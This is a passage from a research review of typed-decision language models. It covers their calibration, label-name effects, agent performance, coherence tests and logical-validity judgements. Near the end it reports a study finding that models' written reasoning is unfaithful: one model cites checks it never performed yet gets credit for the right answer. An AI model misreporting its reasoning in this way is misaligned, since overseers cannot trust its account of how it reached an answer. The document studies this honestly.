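Jev was still more accurate than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, and its error was lower on single yes/no questions (0.052 against 0.113). Qwen had the lower error when one request covered many labels (0.119 against 0.168).

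Some of Jev's accuracy may come from having seen the test questions in training. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet Jev scored 94.3% on the calculation-heavy subjects in MMLU and 91.3% on the rest. Qwen scored lower on the calculation-heavy subjects, with 74.7% against 83.0%. Deußer and colleagues ruled out simple memorisation of answer positions, because Jev's accuracy didn't change when they moved every option to a different letter. They couldn't rule out that Jev had memorised whole questions with their answers. If it had, its high confidence would be justified on the benchmark but not on new questions, so the benchmark would also overstate its calibration.

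Tang and Zheng's review suggests that training a model to return typed decisions adds little by itself. They found no independent evidence that this output makes a model more accurate than an ordinary readout of label probabilities. In the best-controlled comparison they cite, researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model either to return typed decisions or to write its answer, and read the written version's confidence from its label tokens. The AUROC was 0.972 for the typed version and 0.950 for the written one. After temperature scaling, both had a calibration error of 0.050.

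Better calibration may not help a developer decide which answers to accept. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García, 2026) tested Jev on 1,373 medical exam questions, where it was the best-calibrated model, with an error of 0.063. Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 on about half the questions and got 93.4% of those right, but GPT-6 Sol was just as accurate on an equally large share of its answers. Jev also chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 10.5% of 162 questions where that was the right option.

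### Overstating the likeliest outcome

Jev can have a low calibration error on JEVal and still give badly wrong probabilities for events that depend on chance. Duan and colleagues tested this with 100 questions whose exact probabilities can be calculated from numbers in the prompt. For example, if a jar contains 36 red balls, 24 blue, 22 green and 18 white, the probability of drawing a red ball at random is 0.36.

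Jev picked the most likely outcome all 100 times, but it gave that outcome an average probability of 89%, when the true average was 36%. Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities were off by about 3 points on average without reasoning and by 0.1 with it. So the models that were worse calibrated on JEVal gave far better probabilities here.

The two results are compatible because most benchmark questions have one right answer that the evidence or general knowledge can settle, so a model that puts most of its probability on one option will often be right to do so. A few questions about chance barely affect the overall ECE. Suppose a model answers 980 ordinary questions with a confidence of 0.75 and gets 75% right, and answers 20 questions about chance with a confidence of 0.89, but its chosen outcome happens 36% of the time. The ECE is 0.011, although the confidence on those 20 questions is 53 percentage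 points too high.

A choice question may also be ambiguous. Jev's 89% is far too high as the probability of drawing red, but it is a reasonable confidence that "red" is the correct answer to "Which colour is most likely?" Training on questions with an answer key could encourage a model to report its confidence in the answer instead of the probability of the event. But this can't explain a user's report, passed on by Molas (2026) in *Jev can't be calibrated*, that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. This is a single second-hand report, but developers can easily repeat the test.

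The type of question can affect how well calibrated the probabilities are. Tang and Zheng cite a study of simulated populations in which researchers asked a separate noul question about each option and rescaled the results. This gave much better calibrated probabilities than asking one choice question. Deußer and colleagues found choice probabilities well calibrated, but they mostly used questions with one right answer, whereas people in a population give a range of answers.

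Overstated probabilities do the most harm when a program averages them. Duan and colleagues used SII-Decision-27B to simulate about 330,000 voters in the 2024 US presidential election and averaged their probabilities of voting for Kamala Harris. The simulation predicted the winner correctly in 47 of 51 states, one more than an earlier version in which GPT-4o mini wrote each vote. But its errors in predicted vote shares were about twice as large as the earlier version's. The predicted winner is correct as long as the average falls on the right side of 50%, while the predicted vote share depends on every voter's probability.

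### Calibration for each user's cases

Molas argues that no model can be calibrated for every user, because calibration depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model.

Suppose two companies define spam the same way, but spam makes up half of one company's email and a tenth of the other's. A certain kind of message is 7/3 times as common in spam as in genuine email. The odds that such a message is spam are 1 × 7/3 at the first company, a probability of 70%, and 1/9 × 7/3 at the second, a probability of about 21%. If the model is given only the message, it has to return the same probability for both companies, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

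This argument applies equally to ordinary language models, so it is an objection to a general promise of calibrated probabilities, not to typed-decision models in particular. Even if a user states the share of spam in the prompt, the model may not take it into account, given how Jev handled the questions about chance.

Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's calibration varied widely by task, with an error of 0.003 for identifying languages and 0.279 for sorting social media posts by emotion. When a request covered many labels at once, most of them rare, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, but only 4% of the labels applied. On single yes/no questions, its probabilities for "yes" were slightly too low. *Jev-IDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites the crash-report study for the same conclusion, that developers have to check calibration for each model and task.

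Molas suggests treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them on a few hundred of the user's own labelled cases, for example with Platt scaling. In the spam example, the second company only needs to subtract 2.2 from the log-odds, which turns 0.70 into 0.21. This correction is exact only because the two companies are alike except in how much spam they receive.

Sometimes a developer only needs a better threshold. Deußer and colleagues chose thresholds for Jev on 1,000 labelled examples instead of using 0.5. This raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75 on a test of unfair terms in consumer contracts. It made no difference on a test of finding void clauses in German contracts, because Jev didn't rank the void clauses high enough for any threshold to separate them from the others.

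### Option names and their descriptions

In a choice question, each option has a short name and a description, where the developer states the rule for choosing it. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the name or the description. They took 1,200 questions with two options, such as "no" ("No human attention is warranted") and "yes" ("A human should inspect this run"), and swapped the descriptions, leaving everything else unchanged. A model that follows the descriptions would return the other name after the swap, keeping the same decision.

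The table shows how often the decision changed for Jev and for Laya, an open model with a similar interface.

| Option names | Jev (%) | Laya (%) |
|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 32.5 | 76.9 |
| false/true | 31.9 | 49.7 |
| 0/1 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| A/B | 1.7 | 6.0 |

Jev sometimes changes its answer to an identical request, but when Sun and colleagues repeated 300 questions, at most 1.3% of the decisions changed. With yes/no names, the swap lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.58 and Laya's from 0.94 to 0.23, although every answer was still well-formed. An AUROC of 0.23 means that Laya ranked the cases mostly in the wrong order.

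Few developers would give the name "yes" to an option that means no, so these rates are higher than we should expect in practice. But less obvious conflicts are fairly common. For example, a team might name an option "urgent" but describe it as applying only to customers with a certain contract. The result resembles Jang and colleagues' earlier finding that models' verdicts became unreliable when "No" meant "correct".

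Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, traced the cause in open models. Laya's software puts both the name and the description of each option into the model's input. A similar model, VON, receives only the description, so changing the names has no effect on it. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's input, the effect vanished. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy fell from 85% to 23% on questions where the names contradicted the descriptions. They changed no weights in either model. Ordinary language models that scored the same options also showed the effect. The cause is therefore the text the model receives, not the typed output. The researchers didn't test Jev, whose input format is secret.

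Neutral names such as A and B can fix this problem, but they can also lower accuracy. On a set of questions where only the descriptions contained the rule, renaming the options to A and B raised accuracy by 15 points. When Sun and colleagues gave Laya 683 questions with three or more options, replacing the option names with letters lowered its accuracy from 56% to 28%, probably because the original names contained information that Laya needed.

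Azizi and colleagues suggest a simple test that requires no answer key. The developer asks the same question twice, changing only the option names, and compares the probabilities. With Jev, it makes sense to also repeat the original request unchanged, to see how much the answer varies without any renaming. The model's confidence can't replace this test, because when names and descriptions conflicted, the open models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

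### Faster decisions in an agent

Typed-decision models are attractive for agents because agents must choose what to do next many times in one task. Duan and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In the original agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose each tool and wrote its arguments. In the modified agent, Jev chose whether to use a particular tool or reply to the customer, and DeepSeek wrote the arguments or the reply.

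| | DeepSeek alone | Jev and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Median time per task | 267 s | 161 s |
| Time that 95% of tasks stayed within | 696 s | 816 s |

Tasks typically took much less time, but fewer succeeded, and the slowest took even longer. In many of the slow tasks, the agent took a wrong step, then repeated lookups or tried to recover, and failed.

Duan and colleagues attribute the lower success rate mainly to errors that accumulate over a task, but their evidence doesn't settle this. They could not identify one main cause when they examined the failed runs, and they also found empty replies caused by the way the two models were connected. The modified agent had Jev choose the tool and DeepSeek supply the arguments, whereas DeepSeek had originally decided both together. This split could itself have caused failures, because the choice of tool can depend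 on which arguments are available. A fairer test would compare Jev with a second language model that also chooses only the tool and leaves the arguments to DeepSeek. Duan and colleagues also ran each task only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

Deußer and colleagues made a comparison that avoids the split. In text-based games, either Jev or Qwen3.8-27B chose every action from a list without reasoning first. Jev completed 35% of the household tasks in one game and Qwen completed 54.5%, although Jev had been more accurate on most of the single-decision datasets. Jev's common mistakes included repeating an action that had just had no effect.

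## Do a model's forced answers agree with one another?

TypeSafe AI's advice to ask narrow questions and combine the answers in code works only if the answers agree with one another. Researchers can test this agreement, called coherence in the first section, without knowing any of the right answers.

### Tests that need no answer key

Suppose a model must judge whether a report supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open, and the prompt states that exactly one of these labels applies. The rules of probability then constrain how the model's answers to several different questions should relate to one another.

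| Test | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Negation | "Supported" and "not supported" sum to 1 |
| Exclusive and exhaustive options | "Supported", "contradicted" and "open" sum to 1 |
| Consequence | "Not contradicted" is at least as probable as "supported", which implies it |
| Two descriptions of one event | "Not supported" is as probable as "contradicted or open" |
| Question type | "Supported" is as probable in a yes/no question as in a multiple-choice question |

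If an answer fails one of these tests, at least one of the probabilities has to change, but the test doesn't show which. The requirements also depend on the prompt. The three yes/no probabilities can properly sum to more than 1 if the prompt allows more than one label to apply, and to less than 1 if it allows for none applying.

Two earlier papers used such tests where answers are hard to check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, and Paleka and colleagues (2024) developed them for forecasting in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. According to Li and colleagues, language models' forecasts failed both the negation test and the consequence test.

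### The sure-loss argument

The statistician Bruno de Finetti justified the rules of probability with bets. Someone who gives S a probability of 0.70 should be willing to pay 0.70 for a bet that pays 1 if S is true and nothing otherwise. If they also give not-S a probability of 0.60, they should be willing to pay 0.60 for the same kind of bet on not-S. The two bets cost 1.30 together, and exactly one of them pays 1, so the buyer loses 0.30 whether or not S is true.

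When the two probabilities sum to less than 1, a person loses money by selling both bets. Someone who sells them for 0.30 and 0.50 receives 0.80 and then has to pay out 1. Failing the consequence test also guarantees a loss. Suppose a person gives "supported" a probability of 0.60 and "not contradicted" 0.50, then buys a bet on the first and sells a bet on the second at those prices. If the report supports the claim, both bets pay out and cancel, so the person loses the 0.10 difference in price. If the report contradicts the claim, neither bet pays out and the loss is again 0.10. If the report leaves the claim open, only the bet the person sold pays out, and the loss is 1.10.

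A program that uses a language model's probabilities can act inconsistently even if it places no bets. In the first section's example, a pipeline calls in a human when the probability that a claim is unsupported exceeds 0.1. Suppose the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.93. The pipeline infers 0.07 for "unsupported" and lets the claim through. If the developer had instead asked whether the claim was unsupported and the model had answered 0.13, the pipeline would have called in a human. The two answers add up to 1.06, only slightly more than 1, but whether the pipeline calls in a human depends on which question the developer asked.

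### Ten linked questions about each case

Li and colleagues tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items. In 100 of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from a medical paper support a "yes" answer to a research question, a "no" answer or neither. Every question defined the three labels and stated that exactly one applied.

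The researchers asked ten questions about each item. Nine of them asked, for each of the three labels, whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The tenth asked the model to choose among all three. This produced 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. For Qwen, with its thinking mode off, the researchers read the answers to these pairs in two ways, using the rescaled first-token probability and a probability that the model wrote in JSON.

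| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs that missed by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Under the first-token readout, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. The average probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". When Qwen wrote out its probabilities instead, it leaned slightly towards accepting both. So we can't say that Qwen leans towards "yes" or "no" without naming the readout.

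Coherence errors of more than 0.1 were less common in Qwen's stated probabilities than in Jev's, but they were much larger when they occurred. This is probably because Qwen's 960 stated answers took only eight different values, and 70% of them were 0.05 or 0.95. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, so answering 0.95 for one and 0.05 for the other is exactly coherent, while answering 0.95 for both gives an error of 0.90.

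### Where Jev's extra probability comes from

Exactly one of the three labels applies, so a coherent model's probabilities that each label applies must average 1/3, and its probabilities that each does not apply must average 2/3. Comparing a model's actual averages with these values shows which questions cause the incoherence.

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
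|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this label apply? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Does this label not apply? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Does one of the other two apply? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | – |

Jev overrates single labels by about 0.05. The error adds up over three labels, so their probabilities summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Jev underrates "one of the other two applies" by almost as much, so the cause isn't a general lean towards "yes". A developer who checked only the sum of a single label's probability and that of "one of the other two applies" would see an average of 1.00, because the two errors cancel, and might wrongly conclude that Jev had no lean.

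Jev's pattern partly resembles human judgement. Support theory, a psychological account of how people estimate probabilities, predicts that people's probabilities for two opposite hypotheses sum to about 1, but those for three or more hypotheses that cover every possibility sum to more than 1. Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels summed to 0.71, below 1 rather than above it. The theory also predicts that people give "A or B" a higher probability than "not C" when the two mean the same thing. Both models gave "A or B" the lower probability.

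A multiple-choice question avoids the excess, because Jev always returns choice probabilities that sum to 1. But these differed from its yes/no probabilities for the same label by 0.091 on average, and rescaling the three yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 left a difference of 0.096. A developer who has tuned a threshold on yes/no questions therefore shouldn't reuse it for choice questions. The mismatch alone doesn't show which type of question is better.

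On the consequence test, Jev's probability for a statement exceeded its probability for something the statement implied by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, compared with 14.5% for Qwen's first-token readout. Sending all ten questions in one request didn't help, and Jev's answers changed no more than they did when the researchers repeated an identical request.

### What the controls rule out

Jev could look more coherent than Qwen just because it is more confident, since a model that answers near 0 or 1 has less room to miss. Li and colleagues therefore compared 253 pairs in which both models gave the statement a similar probability. Jev missed by 0.028 and Qwen's first-token readout by 0.257, so the gap was as large as before.

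Double negation does not seem to explain Qwen's miss. Qwen might have misread statements such as "The label is not contradiction", but its miss rose to 0.385 when the researchers left out the labels that mean "false" or "no". They also repeated every Jev request and found that random variation would produce a miss of only about 0.013. The results barely changed when they kept only the questions on which Qwen's answer mass was at least 0.8. Jev's answers were also informative, since its most probable label matched the reference label on 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen.

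The most important missing control is a test of how much the answers change when a question is reworded without changing its logic. The researchers used only one wording for each question. Wording seems to matter, because Jev's probabilities for "not this label" and "one of the other two", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its miss of 0.064 on the negation test. The researchers also cite an audit in which Jev's negation misses on topic classification were only 0.016, no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Some of Jev's apparent incoherence may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording. This is less likely to explain Qwen's miss of 0.293, because its probabilities for the two descriptions differed by only 0.106.

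The results also come from one version of Jev and one language model that was not allowed to reason. In another study that the paper cites, GPT-5's answers to complementary questions summed almost exactly to 1, so language models can avoid large misses. However, another audit of Jev, using 4,749 families of related questions, also found it more coherent than several untuned open models.

Jev's misses averaged 0.142 when it gave a label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.018 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token misses were about as large at probabilities near 0 or 1 as at those near 0.5. With Jev, the wording is therefore most likely to change the outcome in a program that acts at a threshold near 0.5.

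### Four tests of an open imitation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, compared question types more broadly. They tested three models called JevK5, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and not TypeSafe's Jev, despite the title. *JevBench* (2026) names Alibi Serikbay as the developer of a 4-billion-parameter JevK5, which adapts the open model Qwen3.5-4B and reads its answer from the probabilities of the option letters. According to *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), an earlier version learned from 3,272 questions produced with a teacher model and an equal amount of public data. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, list JevK5 among the open systems that use Jev's question format but build on existing language models. JevK5 is therefore a separate model, and its failures are not evidence about Jev.

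The benchmark, PrimaCons, has four parts:

- **Opposite questions.** Does a response contain made-up content, and is it factually correct?
- **Broad and narrow labels.** Is a text unsafe, and which of six broad or twelve narrow kinds of harm does it involve?
- **Abstention.** Can a question be answered, and does the model pick "unable to answer" from a list?
- **Labels and descriptions.** Which of four topics does a news story belong to, with and without a description of each topic?

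The table shows the total variation distance between the model's answer distributions for two forms of a question, averaged over the cases. When there are only two possible answers, this distance is the absolute difference between the probabilities the model gives to the same answer under the two forms.

| Comparison | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up, against factually correct | 0.186 | 0.136 | 0.089 |
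| Safe or unsafe, choice against yes/no | 0.295 | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| Twelve kinds of harm, choice against yes/no | 0.489 | 0.632 | 0.511 |
| "Unable to answer" option, against yes/no | 0.193 | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Four news topics, choice against yes/no | 0.439 | 0.241 | 0.223 |
| Four news topics, with against without descriptions | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.044 |

Some of these differences don't break the rules. A threat to publish someone's address could count as both a threat and a violation of privacy, so "yes" would be the right answer to both yes/no questions, while a choice question forces the model to pick one. Liu and colleagues also treat it as an error when two narrow categories sum to more than the broad category that contains them, but the rules allow this if the narrow categories can overlap. The test with opposite questions is closer to a true negation, although a response that avoids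 the question might be neither made up nor correct.

The conflict over abstention matters more for developers. The choice question offered two possible answers and "unable to answer", while the yes/no question asked whether the question could be answered at all. The two responses conflicted in 36.5% of cases for the smallest model, 26.7% for the middle one and 17.2% for the largest. In about 25% of cases, the middle model's yes/no response favoured abstaining but its choice did not, while the reverse happened in only about 4%.

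The options may have caused some of this by giving the model information. When a question was answerable, the list included the right answer, and a model that recognised it had good reason to treat the question as answerable. When the question was unanswerable, both answers on the list were wrong, but the model could still pick one because it looked plausible. A developer who replaces a yes/no check with an "unable to answer" option should expect the model to abstain less, and should measure whether the extra answers are right.

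### Disagreement as a warning sign

Liu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between forms predicts errors. On the opposite questions, they measured the difference between the probability that a response was made up and the probability implied by the reversed question. This difference predicted wrong decisions with an AUROC of 0.91, which is high for a signal that needs no answer key.

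Part of the association is probably built in, because if two forms of a question with one right answer get opposite answers, one of those answers must be wrong. The difference also can't reveal errors that the model makes consistently. If the model gives an accurate response 0.95 for "made up" and 0.05 for "factually correct", the difference is zero even though both answers are wrong.

The signal requires a second call, so it is only worthwhile if it finds errors that the confidence of a single answer doesn't reveal. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Jev's misses were concentrated where it was unsure, so for Jev the two signals may overlap a lot. The second question might add more for a model like Qwen, whose first-token misses were about as large when it was confident as when it was unsure.

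### "True" and "false" in simulated opinions

Incoherence can grow when a model's answers become part of its next question. In simulations of public opinion, each agent is a language model that reports the probability of a claim, sees what its neighbours reported and then reports again. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tested three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in this role.

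The reworded request changed the probabilities as well as the claim. Suppose an agent gives "the token is red" a probability of 0.75 and its neighbours report 0.8 and 0.2. If the token must be red or blue, this is equivalent to giving "the token is blue" a probability of 0.25, with neighbours reporting 0.2 and 0.8. The agent's updated probabilities for red and blue should therefore sum to 1.

On 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, Qwen's two answers summed to 1.18 on average. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the average was 1.19, with 1.35 for claims the fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for those they had refuted. The average for refuted claims was close to 1 because high sums offset low ones, but individual sums still differed from 1 by 0.29 on average. Some of the negated claims differed from the originals in tense or in how certain they sounded, so the pairs weren't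 always exact opposites.

Imel and Qi therefore also built 24 artificial cases with exactly two outcomes each, such as a red or blue token. As a control, which the tests of Jev lacked, they paraphrased each description without changing its meaning and measured how much the answer changed. For all three models, switching to the opposite outcome caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as paraphrasing did. Both outcomes were described positively, so the word "not" can't be the whole explanation. Replacing the second description with an explicit negation increased the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma.

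Qwen's answers were often consistent when the prompt included a record of what had happened, with 215 of 288 pairs summing to exactly 1. In the running simulation, however, restoring the original evidence lowered Qwen's average sum from 1.18 to 0.89, so the error changed direction. A fixed correction for a lean towards "yes" would have pushed the second average further below 1.

To test the effect of repeated reports, the researchers started two groups of eight agents from mirror-image opinions, with each group discussing a different one of the two outcomes. Coherent agents would have kept the groups mirror images, but after five rounds they no longer were in any of the three models. When the agents could see the evidence, the mismatch stayed at roughly 0.23 to 0.28 for Qwen and grew for the other two. Researchers who vary the network or the order of turns but always use the same claim would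 not detect this mismatch.

### Coherence without accuracy

A model that always answers 0.5 passes the negation test perfectly, since its two answers sum to 1, but its answers don't distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. It would fail the test with three labels, where its answers would sum to 1.5. But Li and colleagues describe an equally useless model that passes all their tests by giving 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to each label's negation. A coherent model can also be confidently wrong, for example by giving 0.99 to a false claim and 0.01 to its negation.

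Making a model less confident can improve its coherence score without improving its judgement. If a model gives a statement 0.10 and its negation 0.30, the sum misses 1 by 0.60. Temperature scaling with $\tau=3$ changes these probabilities to 0.32 and 0.43, which reduces the miss to about 0.25, but both answers are still "no". As the temperature rises further, both probabilities approach 0.5 and the miss approaches zero. The same scaling would have reduced Qwen's miss in each of the 196 pairs where its first-token readout was "no" for both statements, without changing any of the answers. It is therefore worth counting contradictory answers as well as measuring the average miss.

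### Repairing the answers afterwards

The simplest repair asks both questions and averages the answers. If $q_0$ is the probability of the statement and $q_1$ the probability of its negation, the repaired probability of the statement is

$$R=\frac{q_0+(1-q_1)}{2}$$

In the betting example, 0.70 and 0.60 become 0.55 for S and 0.45 for not-S. Imel and Qi show that this always lowers the Brier score averaged over the two wordings, by

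$$\frac{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}{4}$$

Here the sum differs from 1 by 0.30, so the repair lowers the score by 0.0225. If S is true, the two original answers have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.225, and the repaired answer has a squared error of 0.2025. The improvement is the same if S is false.

The repaired answer is still worse than the 0.70 that the positive wording gave. In a single case, averaging two different answers can never beat the better of them. Over many cases it can, because neither wording is always the better one, but it isn't guaranteed to. When Imel and Qi repaired their agents' reports in every round and showed the agents the evidence, the average score improved for all three models, but by the last round the repair beat the better of the two original wordings for only one model. A developer with labelled cases should therefore check whether one wording is better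 overall before paying for two calls.

Making the answers satisfy one rule may also leave other rules broken. Applied to Jev's averages in the tests by Li and colleagues, this repair would lower the probability of a single label from 0.380 to 0.353. The probabilities of each statement and its negation would then sum to 1, but those of the three labels would still sum to 1.06. The repair also hides the disagreement, because it turns 0.95 for a statement and 0.85 for its negation into 0.55, the same result it gives for 0.70 and 0.60. Developers who use it should keep the original answers, since the first pair is a much stronger reason to ask for human review.

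Liu and colleagues tried a repair that left JevK5 unchanged and used labelled cases to train a small network to adjust its logits. The network uses the model's hidden state and original probabilities. Its training rewards right answers and penalises differences between the answers to different forms of a question. For the news topics, they trained the network only on the other three parts of the benchmark, to test whether the repair works on a new task. The distance for the news topics is measured between choice and yes/no answers.

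| Test and model | Distance before | Distance after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite questions, 2B | 0.183 | 0.087 | 65.0 | 79.0 |
| Opposite questions, 4B | 0.136 | 0.058 | 71.8 | 82.8 |
| Opposite questions, 9B | 0.086 | 0.057 | 71.2 | 81.0 |
| News topics, 2B | 0.439 | 0.182 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| News topics, 4B | 0.241 | 0.172 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| News topics, 9B | 0.225 | 0.094 | 88.0 | 89.8 |

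On the new task, the answers became much more consistent but only slightly more accurate, except for the 4B model, whose accuracy didn't change. The large accuracy gains on the opposite questions probably come from training on labelled examples of the same task, which could help even without the penalty for inconsistency.

The most striking gain, from 77.7% to 98.5% for the 2B model on the harm test, is also the least convincing, because the test included only unsafe texts. If the figure refers to the decision between safe and unsafe, as seems likely, a network that learned to always answer "unsafe" would score 100%. The repair also made some results worse. The 2B model's probability gap on abstention rose from 0.188 to 0.226, although its share of contradictory decisions fell by half. Because the network needs the model's hidden states, developers can't apply it to a closed model such as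 Jev.

Adjusting a model's probabilities for other reasons can make them less coherent. The software that Geuter and colleagues released with their decision models moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. If a model gives a statement 0.52 and its negation 0.53, the two sum to 1.05, but the program receives 0.801 for both, a sum of 1.60. Developers should therefore run the negation test on the numbers their program receives, after all corrections and rounding.

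## Does the chosen answer follow from the evidence and the stated reasons?

A model's answers can agree with one another and still have no support in the evidence. Someone who wants to rely on an answer needs to check three separate things: whether it is correct, whether it follows from the premises the model received, and whether the reasons the model wrote down produced it. We can check the first against an answer key and the second with logic. The third depends on what caused the answer inside the model, so we can't check it by reading the reasons, however good they are.

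### Right answers from invalid arguments

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives this example: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The premises and the conclusion are true, but the argument is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that mice, which also need water, are flowers. If a program records only the answer "roses are flowers", the record doesn't show that the reasoning was invalid.

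Language models can also reach right answers through invalid reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested six models on 215 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the correct answer, $n=1$ only. To rule out larger values of $n$, however, it tried only one combination of numbers for $n=2$, which failed, and then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in its reply. In a separate chat, the same model classed this step as invalid.

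When the researchers had models solve the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut of this kind, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so the shortcuts weren't random slips. For all three developers tested, the version that reasons at length took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary version. Both versions would get full credit on a test that marks only the final answer.

### Forced judgements of validity

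Developers can also ask a model directly whether a conclusion follows. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, put 14,320 yes/no questions of this kind to 29 models. The questions cover 13 patterns of inference with words such as "might", "probably" and "must", ten of them valid and three invalid. Each pattern appears in an affirmative form and in a negated form that reverses the right answer:

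| Premise | "Is it true that Savir will probably be there?" | "Is it false that Savir will probably be there?" |
|---|---|---|
| Savir must be at the party (valid) | Yes | No |
| Savir might be at the party (invalid) | No | Yes |

In other versions, the question is whether the conclusion is correct, whether it is valid to draw it, or whether it follows. The researchers switched off reasoning where they could and read the first token of the answer, so the results describe immediate judgements.

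A model's "floor" is its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right or its accuracy on questions where "no" is right, whichever is lower. This measure exposes models that lean towards one word, since a model that always answers "yes" has a floor of 0%. Guessing at random gives a floor of 50%, and only nine of the 29 models exceeded that.

| Model | Valid, affirmative (%) | Valid, negated (%) | Invalid, affirmative (%) | Invalid, negated (%) | Floor (%) |
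|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 37.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 49.1 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.1 | 71.0 | 88.7 | 23.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 87.8 | 9.5 |

Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to nearly everything and still scored 54.8% overall, so the floor is useful. But the benchmark probably understates how well the strong models reason, because part of the answer key is doubtful. "Savir might be at the party" neither implies nor rules out that he probably will be. A careful reasoner with no "can't tell" option could answer "no" to both questions in the second row of the first table, and the benchmark would mark the second "no" as wrong. The strong models did worst on these items. When asked whether drawing the conclusion was "valid" or "invalid", which leaves no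 such doubt, Gemma 4 31B scored 100%, Sonnet 88% and Opus 84%.

The wording "Does it not follow that...?" causes a second problem. Average accuracy was 67.7% for "Does it follow that...?" and 29.2% for the negated version. In English, "Does it not follow?" often invites the listener to agree. A perfect reasoner who took it that way would get every affirmative question right and every negated one wrong. The strongest models scored between 50% and 53% on the two versions together, which fits this explanation. Similarly, when Hasan and colleagues replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", Sonnet's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. They acknowledge that the "not" wording is ambiguous, so developers should avoid it in prompts.

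The affirmative questions are therefore the fairest test. On these, ten models correctly judged more than half of the valid inferences and more than half of the invalid ones. Gemma 4 31B made few mistakes on either kind. Sonnet accepted almost every valid inference but also about a third of the invalid ones, which is a serious weakness in a model that has to check arguments.

One invalid inference is "probably A, probably B, so probably both". Two claims that are each 60% likely may be true together only 20% of the time. Sonnet rejected this inference 96.5% of the time when it was about two people going to the same party, but only 56.5% of the time when it was about one person attending an event and giving a presentation. For Qwen3 14B, the rate fell from 100% to 4%. The logical form is the same, but someone who gives a presentation at an event also attends it, so "both" is as likely as the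 presentation alone. The models may have relied on this background knowledge, which makes the conclusion reasonable but isn't among the stated premises.

### The belief effect

Psychologists showed in the 1980s that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models have a similar bias, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes a later study in which models had to choose between plausible and implausible conclusions. The models tended to pick the plausible ones as valid, whether or not they followed from the premises.

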